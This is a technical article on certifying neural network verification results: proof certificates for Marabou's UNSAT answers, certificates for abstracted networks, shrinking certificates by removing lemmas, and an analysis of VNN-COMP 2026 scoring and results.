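A counterexample certifies a SAT answer, because anyone can run the network on it. An UNSAT answer needs a longer record. For the verifier Marabou, Isac and colleagues use a format from 2022, a tree with the same shape as the verifier's search. Each internal node is a split, and each leaf is a subproblem whose linear constraints contradict each other.

To prove a contradiction at a leaf, the certificate stores one multiplier for each linear equation. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers and adds them up, which gives a single equation

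c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0.

It then computes Δ, the largest value the left-hand side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If Δ is negative, the equation cannot hold. Farkas' lemma, a standard result in linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other.

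For example, take f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] again, and define a violation as y ≥ 1.2. Let a₁ and a₂ be the neurons' outputs, so a₁ + a₂ − y = 0.

| Part of the region | Upper bound on a₁ | Upper bound on a₂ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First neuron active, x ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| First neuron inactive, x ≤ 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |

Both branches give a contradiction, although the whole region does not. The active branch also uses the bound a₂ ≤ 0, which doesn't follow from linear equations alone, so the certificate includes a lemma for it. The second neuron's input is z₂ = −x, which gives z₂ ≤ 0, so its ReLU outputs 0. The certificate has three vectors of multipliers, one for the lemma and one for each leaf.

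The checker confirms that every split has both branches, that each lemma follows from earlier bounds, and that Δ is negative at every leaf. The check doesn't depend on why the verifier split a particular neuron. A poor choice makes the tree larger but doesn't invalidate the proof.

The checker must also be reliable. Isac and colleagues used Marabou's built-in checker and plan to extend a formally verified one to handle lemmas. On one ACAS Xu query, their runs either failed the check or ran out of memory, probably because the proof-producing version of Marabou is numerically unstable on that query.

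### Certificates for merged networks

A certificate for a merged network must also show that the merged network's possible outputs include those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a certificate with a separate part for each claim. It uses CORA's form of merging, which turns biases into intervals, so the merged network produces a set of outputs, N̄(x), for each input x.

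One part of the certificate proves that N(x) lies in N̄(x) for every x in the region, and the other proves that N̄(x) never contains a violation. Together they rule out a violation in the original network N.

We want to prove that the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x/2) satisfies y ≤ 1.2 for x in [0, 1]. The second neuron's output lies in [0, 0.5] and has weight −1, so we can remove the neuron and add the interval [−0.5, 0] to the output's bias. Checking this abstraction only requires confirming the range and the multiplication by −1. The abstract network outputs at most 1, which proves the property.

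For a network with several layers, the proof proceeds one layer at a time. It first writes every bias as an interval containing a single number, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Each later step merges neurons in one layer and proves that the new set of outputs contains the previous one. The checker can reconstruct the intermediate networks from the original network and the final abstract one, so it doesn't have to choose which neurons to merge.

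Marabou expects each bias to be a single number, so the paper gives two ways to handle a bias that is an interval. The verifier can replace the equation for the neuron's input with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval, or treat the bias as an extra network input restricted to that interval.

The refinement loop produces a certificate only at the end. Any verifier can check the abstract networks, and spurious counterexamples trigger refinement. If the threshold in the example were 0.8, the abstract network would allow an output of 1 at x = 1, where the original outputs 0.5, so the loop would have to restore the removed neuron. Once the verifier returns UNSAT, a proof-producing verifier solves the final abstract query again and records the proof. If proof production fails, the loop refines the network and tries again. As written, the loop never stops if proof production still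 fails on the fully restored network.

The paper predicts that smaller networks will give shorter certificates, but it describes work in progress and has no implementation or measurements. A smaller network can be a looser abstraction and need more splits, which would make its certificate longer.

### Shorter certificates

Marabou records a lemma whenever it uses a ReLU to tighten a bound, even if the final proof never uses that bound. On ACAS Xu, the average certificate contained 302,021 vectors. Isac and colleagues shorten certificates by tracing the proof backward. At each leaf, their program keeps the lemmas that supply a bound used in Δ, does the same for the proofs of those lemmas, and deletes the rest.

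It can often remove more lemmas, because Δ may be well below zero. Removing a lemma restores the variable's original bound, which raises Δ. In the active branch of the example, removing the lemma raises the bound on a₂ from 0 to 1 and Δ from −0.2 to 0.8, so the lemma is needed. If a violation required y ≥ 2.1 instead, Δ would rise from −1.1 to −0.1, and the lemma could be removed.

The program removes lemmas in order of how much they raise Δ, starting with the smallest increase. This order removes as many lemmas as possible from a single vector's proof, because each removal uses as little of the available margin as possible. The published pseudocode mistakenly also allows removals that raise Δ to exactly 0, which is no longer a contradiction. This would happen in the example if a violation required y ≥ 2. A correct checker would reject such a certificate, so the error could spoil a valid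 proof without letting a false one pass.

The smallest set of lemmas for each vector doesn't always give the smallest certificate overall. Suppose Δ is −1 and removing two lemmas would raise it by 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. The program can remove only one of them, and would normally remove the first. But if another part of the proof uses that lemma, removing the second is better. The program therefore doesn't try to remove lemmas that it already has to keep. A "global" version also tries to remove the lemmas with the most dependencies first, since this may make many others unnecessary.

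The table shows average results for the global version on queries that every version solved. The last column is the change in the time to verify a property and record its certificate.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before (s) | Checking time after (s) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 | +8.4% |
| Control safety (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 | +20.2% |
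| Digits (from the CORA team) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633.5 | 365.3 | +10.0% |
| Wine types | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +7.3% |
| Sentences (SafeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +8.1% |

The certificates shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking took 29% to 88% less time. Most of this came from tracing dependencies. On the digits, tracing alone gave the lowest average combined time for verification and checking, at 1,719 seconds, compared with 1,771 for the global version and 2,911 without reduction.

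Deleting lemmas during the search also saves memory. With a 16-gigabyte limit, the original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. The version with tracing alone solved 151 and never ran out of memory, while the global version solved 140. On the wine benchmark, where certificates shrank least, the global version solved three fewer queries than the original.

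This certificate format does not yet cover abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation. Adding it would require proofs that the linear relaxations are valid. The fastest verifiers depend on bound propagation, so the competition has to compare their answers without certificates.

### How the 2026 competition worked

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The organizers ran each tool on one of three types of cloud computer that cost the same to rent. Two of the types had a GPU. Teams proposed benchmarks and voted on them. The benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants formed the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. Six benchmarks with fewer votes formed an extended track with 245 queries.

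A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Speed didn't matter as long as the tool finished within the time limit. On each benchmark, the best tool scored 100 and the others received a proportional share, with negative totals counted as zero. The highest possible score in the regular track was therefore 2,400, and a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080.

Ladner and colleagues also describe stricter checks on counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the query's conditions, so a true property could be judged false. For example, suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], and a counterexample must produce an output of at least 1.00005. No input in [−1, 1] does, but x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample if the rules allowed inputs slightly outside the interval.

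In 2026, the input had to meet its conditions exactly. The organizers then ran the network in a fixed software environment and checked the output. If the output missed its conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organizers could not use its answer to penalize tools that reported UNSAT. In the example, a tool that wrongly submitted x = 1, where the output is 1, would earn 10 points, the same as tools that correctly answered UNSAT.

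### Results and kinds of refinement

The table lists the top seven tools in the regular track, plus SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that placed ninth. The last column is based on each team's own description.

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Penalties | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | Branch and bound, cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | Branch and bound on a GPU |
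| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | Splits inputs in small networks, neurons in large ones |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | Search with learned conflicts |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | Moves from coarse to finer and then exact output sets |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | Splits inputs and neurons, encloses unsafe inputs |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | Branch and bound |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | None |

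α,β-CROWN also won the extended track with the maximum score of 600, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

None of the thirteen descriptions mentions merging neurons. CORA's entry relies on splitting, although the CORA toolbox also supports merging. Marabou, which most of the merging experiments used, did not take part. The results therefore show that the leading tools did well without merging, but not how a good merging tool would have ranked.

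α,β-CROWN solved every query in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. Five image benchmarks accounted for 190 of the 209 queries it failed to solve:

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 152 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 |

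The last benchmark was deliberately difficult. Its developer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries, then selected 60, including 18 that the tool had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. On a traffic sign benchmark, no tool proved any property, and all 36 of α,β-CROWN's solutions were counterexamples.

ACAS Xu allows a comparison over a longer period. The original properties took from seconds to days to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Some of this progress comes from faster hardware. The new rules for counterexamples complicate comparisons between recent years, even where the benchmarks match. The organizers suggest adding benchmarks designed to measure progress from year to year.

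### Which component deserves the credit

The competition compares whole tools. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation, optimized slopes, neuron splitting, cutting planes and, on smaller networks, integer programming. Its score doesn't measure how much each component contributed.

SuperSimple does no splitting, so its results give a rough indication of what refinement adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation with optimized slopes, using the same software library as α,β-CROWN. The table counts the properties each tool proved.

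| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 120 | 121 |
| CORA image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 96 |
| SafeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |

Refinement was almost unnecessary for the malware classifiers but probably made a large difference on ACAS Xu and SafeNLP. The networks in ReluSplitter were altered to have more unstable neurons but still compute the same functions, so we expect splitting to help there.

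The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN ran with one. On CIFAR-100, where the networks have millions of parameters, the time limit may also explain part of the difference. Measuring the effect of splitting alone would require running the same tool on the same computer with and without splitting, then repeating this for the other components.

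An error unrelated to the verification method can also lower a score. Agate, which uses interval bounds and input splitting, received 955 penalties and a score of zero. Its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

### Answers without proofs

Tools are penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so not every penalty means a false proof. Penalties can still change the ranking. NeuralSAT received 86 on SafeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, and scored zero on both. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished with about 1,866 points, ahead of PyRAT.

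α,β-CROWN's only penalty was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. SuperSimple's 14 penalties and CORA's only one were on SAT ReLU, a set of logic problems encoded as networks, with answers known in advance. A satisfying assignment puts the outputs exactly on the boundary of a violation, where a tiny rounding error can change the result. This may explain some of the penalties, but the report doesn't give their causes.

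Tools do not have to submit a proof with an UNSAT answer, so on most benchmarks the organizers can identify a false one only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported UNSAT for all 200 queries, and the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, for 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks and α,β-CROWN's score fell to 61.5. ACT's answers may all be correct, but its results on the distribution shift benchmark are a reason for caution. It found one of the eight known violations there and received seven penalties.

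SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer states that its UNSAT answers are unsound, yet 204 of them earned points. One of these, on the image generation benchmark, was for a query that neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck decided. Under the scoring rule, a guess raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16.

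Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal. SobolBox could not meet such a requirement by sampling alone. The leading tools would need certificates that cover bound propagation and cutting planes as well as splits. They would also need a checker fast enough for the nearly 2,000 properties that α,β-CROWN reported as proved in the regular track.
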